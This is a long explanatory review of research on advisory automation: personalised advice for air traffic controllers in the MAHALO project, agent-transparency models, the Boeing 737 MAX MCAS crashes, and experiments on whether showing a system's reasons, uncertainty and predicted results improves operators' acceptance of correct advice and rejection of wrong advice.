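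Before the main experiment, each controller resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand, meeting each of six situations six times. Westin and colleagues used these solutions to train a neural network that took an image of the solution space diagram and predicted what a controller would do, such as turning aircraft A right by 11 to 15 degrees. For the group advice, they had 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, including the Italian data.

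For personal advice, the researchers had only six solutions to each situation from each controller, too few for the network to learn from reliably. They therefore identified each controller's preferences themselves by looking for patterns in the solutions. A few controllers did nearly the same thing every time, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much distance they left. Some of the personal advice therefore reflected only a weak habit.

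The optimised advice came from a program that learned by trial and error, without data from controllers, to adjust an existing method of keeping aircraft apart. That method treats aircraft like electric charges that repel each other and are attracted to their destinations. The program varied how far apart to keep the aircraft and how early to act, and it scored well if it avoided breaches of separation and kept detours short.

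Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers supervised a simulated agent that did routine work and proposed a turn for each conflict, which they could accept or change. In the two test conflicts, the tracks met at 68 and 134 degrees. Each controller saw both conflicts with every combination of advice type (personal, group or optimised) and three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest also added an explanation in words of the distance the system was aiming for.

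The controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with the advice did not favour the same kind throughout:

| Conflict | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised advice above personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised advice above group |
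| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group advice above optimised |

In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was, although the difference was significant only at the lowest level of transparency. They also changed the optimised advice less, altering the planned distance by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice. The personal advice was meant to imitate the controllers' own solutions and evidently failed, so this result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a good imitation.

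The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries. In Italy, it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a fairly tight separation. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most controllers' own solutions, and left much more room. Comparing personal with optimised advice therefore tests different things at the two sites.

Westin and colleagues think separation distance explains much of the pattern. They split the controllers at each site into two groups, according to whether their usual distance was nearer to or farther from the optimised target. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the nearer group did not change the planned distance, while the typical controller in the farther group changed it by 2.57 miles.

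The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Swedish optimised advice aimed for almost the same distance in both conflicts, yet controllers rated it well in one and badly in the other. The split also produced groups of only seven or nine people. The researchers found eleven significant differences between the groups, ten that fitted the explanation and one that contradicted it. If they compared the groups on all seven measures, at every level of transparency and in every conflict, they made 84 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four significant differences.

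### What the explanations did

The team had expected transparency to make controllers more positive about the advice. Transparency had no significant main effect, and responses tended in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as transparency increased, while agreement with group advice rose.

Westin and colleagues offer a sensible reason. A controller who sees only a proposed heading has to estimate how far apart the aircraft will pass. Once the system gives the distance, the controller can compare it with the distance they prefer and see that the two differ. The explanation may have worked as intended and given controllers grounds to disagree.

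Lower agreement can therefore be a good result. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, points out that transparency ought to reduce agreement with a system that gives poor advice. But MAHALO did not test this by including wrong advice, so its results can't show whether the explanations helped controllers recognise errors or only made differences in preference more visible.

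### Does the evidence favour personalisation?

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, go further, saying that MAHALO and a related project, ARTIMATION, have established that it can. CORDIS is more cautious and reports that the effects were mixed.

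The data better support the cautious reading. Controllers agreed significantly more with personal advice than with optimised advice in one conflict out of four, and less in another. MUFASA gives better evidence that controllers like advice resembling their own solutions, but it relied on recordings, and the follow-up found at most a small effect. Neither project showed that a machine can learn an individual controller's style well enough to use it.

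Some evidence suggests that an AI system might be able to learn how an individual controller solves conflicts. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which personal models of twelve novices predicted their solutions better than a model of the whole group did. The predictions were most accurate for people who solved conflicts consistently. A working system would therefore need far more data from each controller than MAHALO collected, and its predictions would still be poor for controllers who solve conflicts inconsistently.

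Group advice needs less data from each person, but it may not suit any individual well. Controllers in MAHALO tended to fall into two clusters, one preferring wider margins and the other tighter, and a compromise could disappoint both. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, controllers gave group advice the lowest agreement ratings and seemed to find it hardest to understand.

### What a good imitation would cost

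A system that copied an operator perfectly would give advice that was quick to check and easy to accept, but the operator would learn little from it. The most obvious benefit would be speed, since the system might find the operator's preferred solution before the operator did. It might also be more consistent than a tired person at the end of a shift.

An AI system that perfectly copied its operator would repeat the operator's mistakes. In an invented example, an air traffic controller overlooks a third aircraft in 2% of conflicts, or 200 in 10,000. A system that copies the controller overlooks it in the same 200 cases, and its agreement makes the mistake look safe. A system that also errs in 2% of cases, but independently, shares the controller's mistake in only about 4 cases in 10,000. In the other 196 or so, the two disagree, which gives the controller a chance to find the error. This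 helps only if the controller looks into disagreements, which an operator under time pressure may not do.

Westin warns that strategic conformance, a match between how the system and the operator solve problems, can also increase acceptance and trust whether or not the system performs well. Misuse may then increase as disuse falls.

Personalised advice can also get in the way of teamwork. Westin, Borst and Hilburn note that a controller who takes over from a colleague has to understand what that colleague was doing and why. If the system has learned a different style for every controller, the incoming controller may inherit a half-finished plan that they would never have made. Shared procedures reduce such surprises by making people work more alike, and Westin thinks this uniformity may suit airline cockpits better.

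The case for matching an operator's way of solving problems is strongest when several solutions are equally safe and experts disagree about which is best. If a controller and the system differ over which of two aircraft to turn, and either choice is safe, resolving the disagreement takes time without making the traffic safer. When one solution is clearly best, an operator's preference for another is a poor reason to change the advice. Cocchioni and colleagues therefore advise against systems that only replicate human decisions. They recommend optimising the solution while taking individual preferences into account, and checking personalised systems against the usual measures of performance.

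### Letting operators adjust the advice

Westin and colleagues propose a compromise in which operators tune a few parameters and the system optimises everything else. They consider separation margin the most promising parameter to start with. A controller might ask for at least 8 miles between aircraft, and the system would look for the shortest detour that provides it. Nobody could set the margin below the legal minimum.

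This would avoid the main problem in MAHALO, because the system would no longer have to infer a whole style from a handful of examples. It would also show the drawbacks of a preference. In the right-angle crossing described above, raising the margin from 6 to 8 miles means the second aircraft must reach the crossing about 21 seconds later. That delay seems small for one pair of aircraft, but a busy sector might not have room for it every time.

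In MAHALO, operators could also change individual proposals through an ordinary clearance menu, the list of instructions that controllers already use. They could adjust the proposed turn by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. The Swedish version also let them reject the proposal and move the other aircraft. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers generally liked this freedom. Some will use it to make a good solution worse, but under the guidelines, that is an acceptable risk for keeping controllers involved, since they remain responsible for safety.

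Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest a different compromise, in which the system starts by imitating its operators and gradually moves towards better solutions as they come to trust it. This might help in the first months, when controllers who don't trust the system won't use it and so can't learn to trust it. But trust formed while the system was repeating operators' own ideas is a poor guide to whether its later advice is good. Operators would at least need to know when its behaviour changed, and have some evidence that the new solutions were better.

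The tunable margin is still a proposal that followed from MAHALO, and the project did not test it. A margin setting would also cover only part of what controllers disagree about. According to CORDIS, MAHALO's advice always moved one aircraft, which did not suit controllers who prefer to turn both slightly. Designers could add a setting for that too, but anyone taking over the position would then have to learn the previous controller's settings along with the traffic.

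## What should the interface show about the system's workings?

A controller who takes over a position can account for the previous controller's settings only if the display shows them. The same is true of a system's goals, reasons and predicted results. But operators have little time to read, so designers have to choose what to show, and some choose to show nothing.

### Three levels of information

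*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) offers a model (SAT) for deciding what to show. It was written for soldiers who supervise robots and unmanned vehicles, and is based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints behind the plan. Level 3 covers the results it predicts, how likely they are and how uncertain the prediction is.

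Suppose a guard supervises several drones at a harbour. At night an unknown boat approaches the fuel pier, and the system recommends sending drone 3. The screen might read:

| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Goal: identify the boat near the fuel pier. Proposal: send drone 3 now, by the northern route. Fuel: 62%. |
| 2. Reasons and constraints | Drone 2 is closer but has no night camera. The northern route avoids the airport's no-fly zone. |
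| 3. Predicted results and uncertainty | Arrival in 7 to 9 minutes. Fuel on return: 25% to 32% (minimum 20%). Identification succeeds in about 8 of 10 similar cases, fewer in fog. |

Each level can expose a different mistake. The guard may notice from level 1 that the system has picked out the wrong boat. Level 2 can reveal an outdated fact. If a technician fitted drone 2 with a night camera this morning, the reason for passing it over no longer holds. Level 3 may show that the drone will arrive too late, because the boat will reach the pier in five minutes.

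Most of this can be shown without text. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which larger icons mark vehicles that can reach the target sooner and fainter icons mark those less suited to the task. Drone 2 would appear large but faint, so the guard could quickly see why the system had not chosen the nearest drone. Chen and colleagues also recommend showing uncertainty as ranges or graphics rather than bare probabilities, which people tend to misread. For example, a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1.

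The levels of the SAT model do not have to build on one another as Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its likely outcome. Like Lee and See, they aim for calibrated trust rather than greater trust.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* later extended the model to include information flowing from the operator to the system. If a plan depends on three constraints and the operator knows that one no longer matters, the operator should be able to tell the system to drop it. This requires level 2, which lets the operator see the constraints.

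The model is more useful as a checklist than as a specification. Chen and colleagues list a system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reports that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, even within the laboratory that produced the model. Experiments have also given mixed results on whether the levels help operators.

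### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

In some other fields, "transparent" means nearly the opposite. Engineers who build remotely controlled machines call a control transparent when the operator stops noticing it. An operator using a good robot arm to turn a valve on the seabed can focus on the valve and forget the arm. Skraaning and colleagues, who study automation for nuclear plants, call this "seeing-through" transparency and the kind in the SAT model "seeing-into" transparency. They suggest renaming the second kind "apparency" to avoid confusion.

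They give electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, as an example of a system that designers are right to hide. It saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to explain its workings to drivers. A driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation. The system also helps the driver turn the car in the direction they are already steering. A dashboard light warns of faults, so drivers don't need to understand the system to know whether it is working.

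### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's fuel-efficient engines were too large to fit under the wings of the old 737, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the aircraft more likely to pitch up too steeply, which can make the wings lose lift (a stall). Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive. So it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically.

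KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, explains how MCAS worked. The aircraft had a sensor on each side that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle passed a threshold, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later. Pulling back on the column, which normally interrupts automatic nose-down movements on a 737, did not interrupt MCAS.

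Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that an engineer had installed the day before. Its reading differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides soon showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the crew brought it back up. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the crew never finished. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the next nose-down movements enough. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

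Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Ethiopia's investigators report in *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) that the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right sensor never read more than 15.3. Four automatic nose-down commands followed, although the stabiliser did not move on the third. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

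### What the pilots did not know

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. According to FlightGlobal, the Indonesian inquiry found no mention of it in the crew manuals or training, and no procedure for false angle-of-attack readings. Boeing had asked the US regulator for permission to leave MCAS out of the manual. Skraaning and colleagues quote the minutes of a Boeing meeting: if the company presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They also report that Boeing considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure but merged it with the failure light for an older system. Even a separate light would not have shown when MCAS was acting.

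The pilots also did not know that their sensors disagreed. The certified design included an "AOA DISAGREE" message on every aircraft, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for a later update. Pilots who knew the message from earlier 737s could reasonably have taken its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

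These omissions mattered because Boeing relied on the pilots as a safeguard. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

However, a crew could survive the fault without knowing about MCAS. The same aircraft had suffered it the evening before, with a third pilot in the cockpit. That crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and flew on to Jakarta. But the captain's written report mentioned neither the nose-down movements nor the switches that had stopped them. KNKT attributes these gaps to his incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected. The lack of information about MCAS may therefore also have harmed the next crew by making it harder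 for the previous crew to warn them.

By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had disclosed that MCAS existed. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the official finding that recovery was impossible without a suitable procedure or training. The US investigators, the NTSB, call the complaint about missing documentation misleading, since Boeing had informed all operators four months before the crash. Both views have some merit. Pilots can learn from a bulletin that a system exists, but the bulletin can't show them during an emergency that this system is what keeps pushing the nose down, and the MAX cockpit had no indicator that did.

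Better information might still not have saved either aircraft. Both crews already faced a shaking control column and conflicting instruments, and they could have missed another message. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors, and they regard the crashes as a warning about seeing-through design, not a refutation of it. Boeing's remedy addressed both the system's design and pilots' knowledge of it. The Independent reported that the company added protection against false sensor data, reduced the force of MCAS and updated the manuals and training.

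Stability control supports what the driver is trying to do, while a false reading made MCAS work against the pilots. The comparison suggests that designers can hide a function if its failures do little harm, or if operators can handle them without knowing the cause. If safety depends on operators diagnosing a failure, they need to know about the function beforehand and see when it acts.

### A simplified rationale

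Full seeing-into transparency is hard to achieve with neural networks. A network's output depends on a huge number of values adjusted during training, and even its developers can't simply read the reason for an output from them. Researchers in explainable AI mainly either use a simpler model that people can follow or keep the complex model and explain its outputs afterwards. Skraaning and colleagues point out that more capable systems have so far tended to be harder to understand, so an industry that insists on simple models may have to give up some performance.

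One proposal, called "attainable comprehension", is to give operators a simplified rationale for the system's decisions without requiring them to understand its inner workings. The system would be a "translucent box", a middle course between a glass box, whose workings are fully visible, and a black box, whose workings are hidden.

For example, a neural network might estimate an 80% chance that a cooling pump will fail within a week. A second program replaces each sensor reading in turn with a normal value and runs the network again each time. With normal vibration, the estimate falls to 15%, but with normal temperature it falls only to 76%. The screen therefore shows vibration as the main reason for the estimate. The operator still doesn't know how the network processes vibration, but can send someone to check the pump.

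A simplified rationale leaves things out. In the pump example, the program changes one reading at a time, so it could miss a danger that arises only from two readings together. A rule that reproduces 97% of a network's past decisions may fail in the unusual cases where an operator most needs help. Skraaning and colleagues also say that the rationale should help operators justify the system's decisions and build trust in them. This aim is risky because a convincing explanation of a wrong recommendation would increase misuse, so a good rationale also has to give operators grounds for rejecting advice.

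Skraaning and colleagues found no established method for designing a translucent system. They suggest relationships such as that between a horse and rider as a possible starting point. A rider can't follow a horse's thinking but learns which signs to watch for and when to take a firmer hold. This learning takes practice, and an update to a neural network could suddenly make some of what an operator has learned obsolete.

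### Showing the limits of the situation

Ecological interface design avoids much of this difficulty by displaying the physical limits on what operators can do, regardless of how the machine reasons. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the approach around 1990 for complex plants. It uses shapes, colours and distances to show limits that people would otherwise have to calculate. Chen and colleagues describe a fuel display in which each block stands for part of the tank and a red line marks the level at which a vehicle must refuel. If a proposed plan would use fuel below that line, the blocks turn red.

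The solution space diagram from air traffic control does the same for headings. In the right-angle crossing described earlier, aircraft A flies east, aircraft B flies north, and they will reach the crossing at the same time. If B holds its course, A will pass within 5 miles of it on any heading from about 80 to 100 degrees (due east is 90), so the diagram marks those headings as blocked.

Now suppose a third aircraft blocks headings from 98 to 115 degrees, and an advisory system has overlooked it. The system recommends a heading of 105 degrees and explains that A will then pass about 7 miles behind B. The explanation is true, and a controller who reads nothing else may accept the advice. But the diagram shows that 105 degrees lies inside the area the third aircraft blocks, so the controller can reject the advice without knowing how the system arrived at it. This check works equally well for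 a neural network and a simple formula.

This check requires accurate data that do not share the advisory system's errors. If the third aircraft were also missing from the diagram's data, the heading would look safe. Similarly, in both 737 MAX crashes, a false sensor reading misplaced the striped band that marked dangerously low speeds on the captain's display. A display of physical limits can therefore mislead operators as a bad explanation can, and they may be less likely to question it because it looks like fact.

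Chen and colleagues report that ecological displays consistently helped operators understand and predict what automated systems would do. But the displays in those studies also showed the system's intentions and abilities, so the results don't isolate the effect of showing physical limits. The approach also better suits work with limits that engineers can calculate, such as which headings are blocked, than work like looking for sepsis or sorting evidence in an investigation, which has no comparable boundaries to draw.

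### What to show, to whom and when

A designer can test each item on the interface by asking whether it could change what the operator does. A light showing that MCAS was active would have passed this test, because it could have prompted the pilots to switch off the stabiliser's motor. The system's reasons are most useful when operators may have information that the system lacks, as with the drone's new camera. They are less useful when the operator would act the same way whatever the reason, which is why clinical leaders at Duke accepted a sepsis model that gave none.

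People other than operators also need information about the system. Skraaning and colleagues describe IEEE P7001, a planned transparency standard that distinguishes between users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public. Maintenance staff should be included too. According to KNKT, the missing "AOA DISAGREE" message would have led Lion Air's engineers to a procedure for comparing the sensors, and they would have found the fault. Engineers and investigators may need detailed records that would distract a pilot.

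Timing affects how much an operator can take in. The Lion Air sensors already gave different readings during the takeoff roll, before the pilots had other warnings to deal with. Pilots could learn in training how MCAS works, but they needed to know immediately when it was acting. Similarly, a drone operator might study the reasons for a plan before a mission, then see only changes and predicted results during it unless they ask for more.

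Designers also have to leave things out, and even a small addition can do harm. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system. It had so many variants that some differed in only one small detail, which made them hard to learn and easy to confuse.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports a similar problem with a system that advised people guiding a convoy. When participants knew little about the alternative route, a brief reason such as "Dense fog ahead" made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", removed the benefit. The paper suggests that participants found the time ambiguous, and they could have thought the fog was an hour away. Operators still need to know the age of the information when conditions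 change quickly, as they did for the grid dispatcher whose forecast predated the storm. "Fog reported 1 hour ago" is only slightly longer and much harder to misread.

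## Does showing more improve operators' decisions?

It is hard to predict whether an extra line on the screen will help or harm, as the ambiguous fog report showed. Researchers test this by giving people the same adviser with more or less information about its workings, then comparing hit rates and correct rejection rates. In most of these experiments, people who saw the system's reasons made better decisions than people who saw only its recommendation. In several, though, nearly all the gain came from accepting more right advice, and people still accepted wrong advice about as often.

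### Explanations that exposed errors

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed unmanned vehicles on simulated missions with help from an AI agent. For each mission, the agent proposed a preferred plan A and a fallback plan B. Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, which participants received in messages.

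Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, using text and a diagram to show how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities factored into the plan. The fullest also showed uncertainty, with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and see-through graphics for anything uncertain.

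*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the hit rates and correct rejection rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. The other figures below are calculated from these group averages, so they are approximate.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Good decisions | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
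|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Showing reasons improved both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. Adding notes about uncertainty barely changed the hit rate but raised the correct rejection rate by 14 percentage points. These notes evidently helped people see which plans were doubtful, because general suspicion would also have made them reject more correct advice. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

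Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, compared the same three kinds of display in a simulated base-defence task. People again performed better and calibrated their trust better with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise significantly. But they took longer to respond, which the researchers attribute to the extra reading. The researchers consider the delay small, though it might matter more in a control room.

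The convoy experiment with the fog message gives the clearest evidence that a reason can reduce misuse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), three groups of twenty people guided three vehicles through a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commanders. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 detours around possible hazards, of which 6 were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones by reading messages from command about whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

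| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong detours accepted (of 6) | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 46% |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 81% |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 56% |

Nine of the twenty people who saw the reason accepted no wrong detours, compared with two of the twenty who saw only the recommendation. The reason probably helped because people knew what to check. Someone who reads "Dense fog" can look for a message about fog, but someone who reads only "Change to convoy path recommended" has to work out which hazard prompted the recommendation.

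According to Bhaskara, the three groups wrongly rejected about the same number of good detours, so showing the reason reduced misuse without increasing disuse. Bhaskara also reports that the group with the best record trusted the agent least, rating it significantly lower than the group that also saw the age of the information. A designer choosing a display by these ratings would therefore have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

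Wright and colleagues then repeated the experiment, changing only the map, which now showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the original one. The agent's reason now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong detours. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same two experiments, reports that people with the fuller map rejected more of the agent's recommendations, whatever reasons it gave. They could compare the two routes themselves, so the agent's reason added less new information. When the age of the information was added, people again performed worse and decided faster.

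### Explanations that mostly increased acceptance

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose between two vehicles in each of 200 missions, with help from an automated adviser. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that would change these figures. In one block of 100 missions, the display showed only how much weight the adviser gave each factor. In the other block, it also marked which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, and bar graphs showed the conditions the adviser had taken into account and the scores it predicted.

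With the fuller display, the students accepted correct advice clearly more often, decided faster and reported less workload. They also trusted the adviser more, but did not get better at rejecting its wrong advice. Their sensitivity rose because their hit rate rose, and their bias score moved further towards acceptance.

By definition, the bias score falls when sensitivity rises and the cut-off stays the same, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the students became readier to accept advice in general. Right advice may instead have looked sounder to them while wrong advice looked as sound as before. The scores are consistent with both explanations. In either case, the fuller display did not reduce misuse.

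*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites similar results from other experiments with unmanned vehicles, by Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and by Tatasciore and Loft in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. In both studies, transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but mostly by raising the hit rate. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, greater transparency increased automation bias, lowered the correct rejection rate and reduced sensitivity, meaning people were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

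The source of the adviser's errors may explain part of the difference. According to Bhaskara's 2017 review, the explanations in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues were always accurate, even when the plan was wrong. The students' adviser missed a condition or got its effect wrong while calculating, and its explanation contained the same mistakes.

In an invented example, vehicle 1 needs 12 minutes to reach its target and vehicle 2 needs 14. Rain on vehicle 1's path adds 5 minutes, so vehicle 2 is faster. The adviser doesn't account for the rain and recommends vehicle 1. Its graph shows bars of 12 and 14 minutes, with a green border around the shorter one. To a student who looks only at the graph, vehicle 1 appears faster. To find the error, they have to notice that the rain symbol on the map is missing from the graph. The plainer display had no graph, so a student who wanted to check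 the advice had to use the map.

A detailed explanation can therefore help people who check it to find an error, while making others more likely to accept the error. If both happened among the students, the effects would roughly cancel out and leave the correct rejection rate unchanged. Nobody has tested this account by varying only the source of the errors, and the experiments differ in other ways too. But the account suggests that designers should put the facts a system used beside the current facts, so that operators can notice an omission without searching for it.

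### Confidence labels

About half the students also saw a label on each recommendation, which described the adviser as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these meant the adviser was 90% or 60% likely to be right. The two labels appeared equally often, so in 100 missions the adviser was wrong about 5 times when highly confident and about 20 times when somewhat confident.

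Students who saw the labels paid attention to them but did no better overall than students who didn't see them. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, the students with labels rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and reported more workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong stayed about the same. The experimenters had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to consult the explanation when it mattered most, making the fuller display more useful, but they found no sign of this.

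These labels could improve decisions only slightly. Under the signal detection model, a person with a sensitivity of 1.5 who sets the best possible cut-off makes about 82.5 good decisions in 100 without labels, and about 84.7 if they use the best cut-off for each label. Real users would gain less.

A confidence label is more useful when accuracy differs more between its levels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an adviser for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The adviser was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who could see its current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule for this adviser, although it meant rejecting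 the one low-confidence recommendation in four that was right. The same rule would have been a mistake with the students' adviser, because its low-confidence advice was still right more often than not.

The rest of the evidence on confidence displays is mixed. In two studies, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with an aid that expressed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1. None of these formats improved how people used the aid. However, Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues found that alarms with a middle grade between "ok" and "too high" worked better than alarms with only those two. Their participants had another task to do at the same time, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that people depend more on a confidence signal when they have little time to check the advice itself.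 This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, single-task experiments underestimate how much such signals help busy operators.

### Predicted results

None of these experiments shows what predicted results add on their own. Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty directly to the reasons, and the students got reasons and predicted results together. Bhaskara's 2017 review describes two studies that separated the two.

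In the first, Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had people monitor a simulated robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. Successively fuller displays added the robot's reasons, the resources it expected to use, and its uncertainty about them. The researchers paused the simulation whenever the robot met an obstacle and asked participants about the situation. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated its future best when they saw both its reasons and its expected resource use, significantly better than with reasons alone. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have made decisions.

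The other study, by Wright and colleagues (2015), measured the results of people's choices. Participants planned routes for soldiers and tried to save resources. In the first of two experiments, the displays made no difference. In the second, which added a robot to the team, people who saw reasons used less fuel than people who saw only colour-coded routes. People who also saw a graph of each route's effect on total consumption used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. Battery use did not differ, so the higher fuel use is one unfavourable result among several neutral ones, but one would expect a forecast of consumption to help people save fuel.

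Showing predicted results did worst in a fast computer game. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey recruited 180 people online to shoot down missiles falling towards cities. An agent that was right 80% of the time could aim for the players. Each of six groups had a different visual aid, with two aids for each level of the SAT model. One level 3 aid drew lines between the missiles in the order in which the agent planned to target them.

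When players had the visual aid but did their own aiming, those with the plan display hit 59% of the dangerous missiles, 9 percentage points less than they had without help. The other five groups' scores ranged from 1 point worse to 7 points better than without help. Following a plan that wasn't their own while aiming by hand seems to have distracted players.

The result is weaker evidence about predicted results in general than it appears from the labels, because the agent was not aiming in those sessions and the lines showed a plan that nobody was carrying out. The sorting into levels is also debatable. Daronnat and colleagues put a display of where each missile was heading at level 2, and it improved players' accuracy. Another designer could reasonably have called that display a prediction and put it at level 3, which would have made the results for level 3 look better.

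### Licensed crews and navigators

Students and online volunteers have no professional habits to draw on and nothing at stake. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) instead studied licensed nuclear operating crews in full-plant simulators.

Their first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block an action until it is safe). This automation can change the state of a pump or valve without the crew's involvement, and an operator who doesn't know that a protection system has closed a valve may waste time looking for a fault. In both experiments, crews performed better when the displays showed what the automation was doing.

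In the third experiment, an automated agent took control of the plant and carried out the steps of operating procedures, while separate displays showed the crew what it was doing. The benefits did not reappear, though this doesn't establish that transparency did harm. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be careful about extending the transparency principle from components to agents.

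The result has several possible explanations. A crew that knows a procedure can already predict most of what an agent following it will do, so the crew may have learned little from the display. An agent that runs a whole procedure also has much more to report than an interlock does, and reading those reports on dedicated displays takes attention away from the plant. The third experiment changed the type of automation and its display together, so its results don't establish which change mattered. The result is awkward for the SAT model in particular, because its designers wrote it for agents rather than for components such as valves.

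Studies of ship's navigators provide more favourable evidence. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis that includes five articles by van de Merwe and colleagues, examines systems that automatically steer ships around each other under human supervision. The researchers first observed and interviewed eleven navigators to learn what information collision avoidance requires, then developed displays in workshops with five navigators. In the final experiment, with 34 navigators, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists this experiment, along with studies of soldiers and of supervisors of automated cars, among those with experienced participants that generally support transparency.

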